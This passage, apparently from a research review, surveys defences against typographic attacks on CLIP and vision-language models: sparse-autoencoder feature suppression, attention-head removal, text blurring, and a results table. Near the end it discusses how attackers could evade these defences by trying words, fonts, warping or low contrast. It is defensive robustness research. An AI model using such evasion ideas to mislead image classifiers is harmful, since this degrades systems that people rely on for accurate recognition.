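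Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed shortcuts in CLIP with much smaller gains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and switched off the features that were more active when the cue was present. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% on Waterbirds, and from 77.8% to 81.1% on CelebA, where the task was to recognize gender and the cue was blond hair. Allowing accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points raised these figures to 36.6% and 86.7%.

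### Suppressing CLIP's reading of text

The same approach works better on written labels. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features that responded to text, out of a dictionary of 49,152. CLIP's accuracy on photographs with misleading labels rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT, and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. Combining this with Defense-Prefix, which inserts a learned token before each class name in the captions, raised accuracy on Disentangling to 88%.

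Hufe and colleagues reduce the effect of misleading text on CLIP by switching off some of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image patches. CLIP gathers its overall description of an image in a "class token", and some heads mainly carry written text into it. To find these heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell there. They then removed heads in order of this score, keeping only removals that reduced the effect of misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full point. Removing between 8 and 29 heads, about 5% to 10% of the total, was enough.

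This raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added text by 17 to 22 points, but made the models much worse at reading. On a test of recognizing words in photographs, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest. The defence therefore suits only classifiers that do not need to read text such as road signs or product names.

Hufe and colleagues found that using a separate program to find and blur the text in each image, a simpler defence, worked better than removing heads on all five models. With the second-largest model, accuracy on images with added text was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with heads removed. Blurring changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. However, it requires running the text detector on every image, while removing heads adds no work once the model is in use.

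Liu and colleagues later described a way to find the text-reading heads without labelled images. They learn a separate dictionary of features for each head and look at the images that activate each feature most. The feature probably represents a kind of object if these images resemble one another, or text if they have little in common except writing. The table gives average accuracy over five versions of CLIP.

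| Defence | No text added | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Removing heads (Hufe and colleagues) | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Removing heads (Liu and colleagues) | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Removing heads only when unusually active (Liu and colleagues) | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

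The method in the last row checks each image and suppresses a head only if the head's output is much larger than on images without text. This recovers most of the accuracy lost on clean images but gives up some protection. The choice of heads matters. Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random sets of the same size in each model, and none did better than the selected heads on images with added text, but on the largest model the best random set came within 0.2 points.

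Neither team tested an adaptive attack. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't compute gradients through a choice of words. This rules out attacks that need gradients, but an attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever worked, as label-only attacks do with pixels. Changing the word or font may not help much, because Liu and colleagues found nearly the same heads in the smallest model whether they used scrambled letters or real words. They consider extreme warping and very low contrast more plausible ways around the defence.

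The benefit is much smaller in models that answer questions about images. Many of these use the representations of all the patches, so text in the image can affect the answer without passing through the class token. Liu and colleagues adapted their method by setting the output of the selected heads to zero. This gave modest gains on two model families, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and no significant gain on a third, InternVL3.5. On Gemma 3, the gain was about one point, and removing random heads did almost as well except on the hardest questions.
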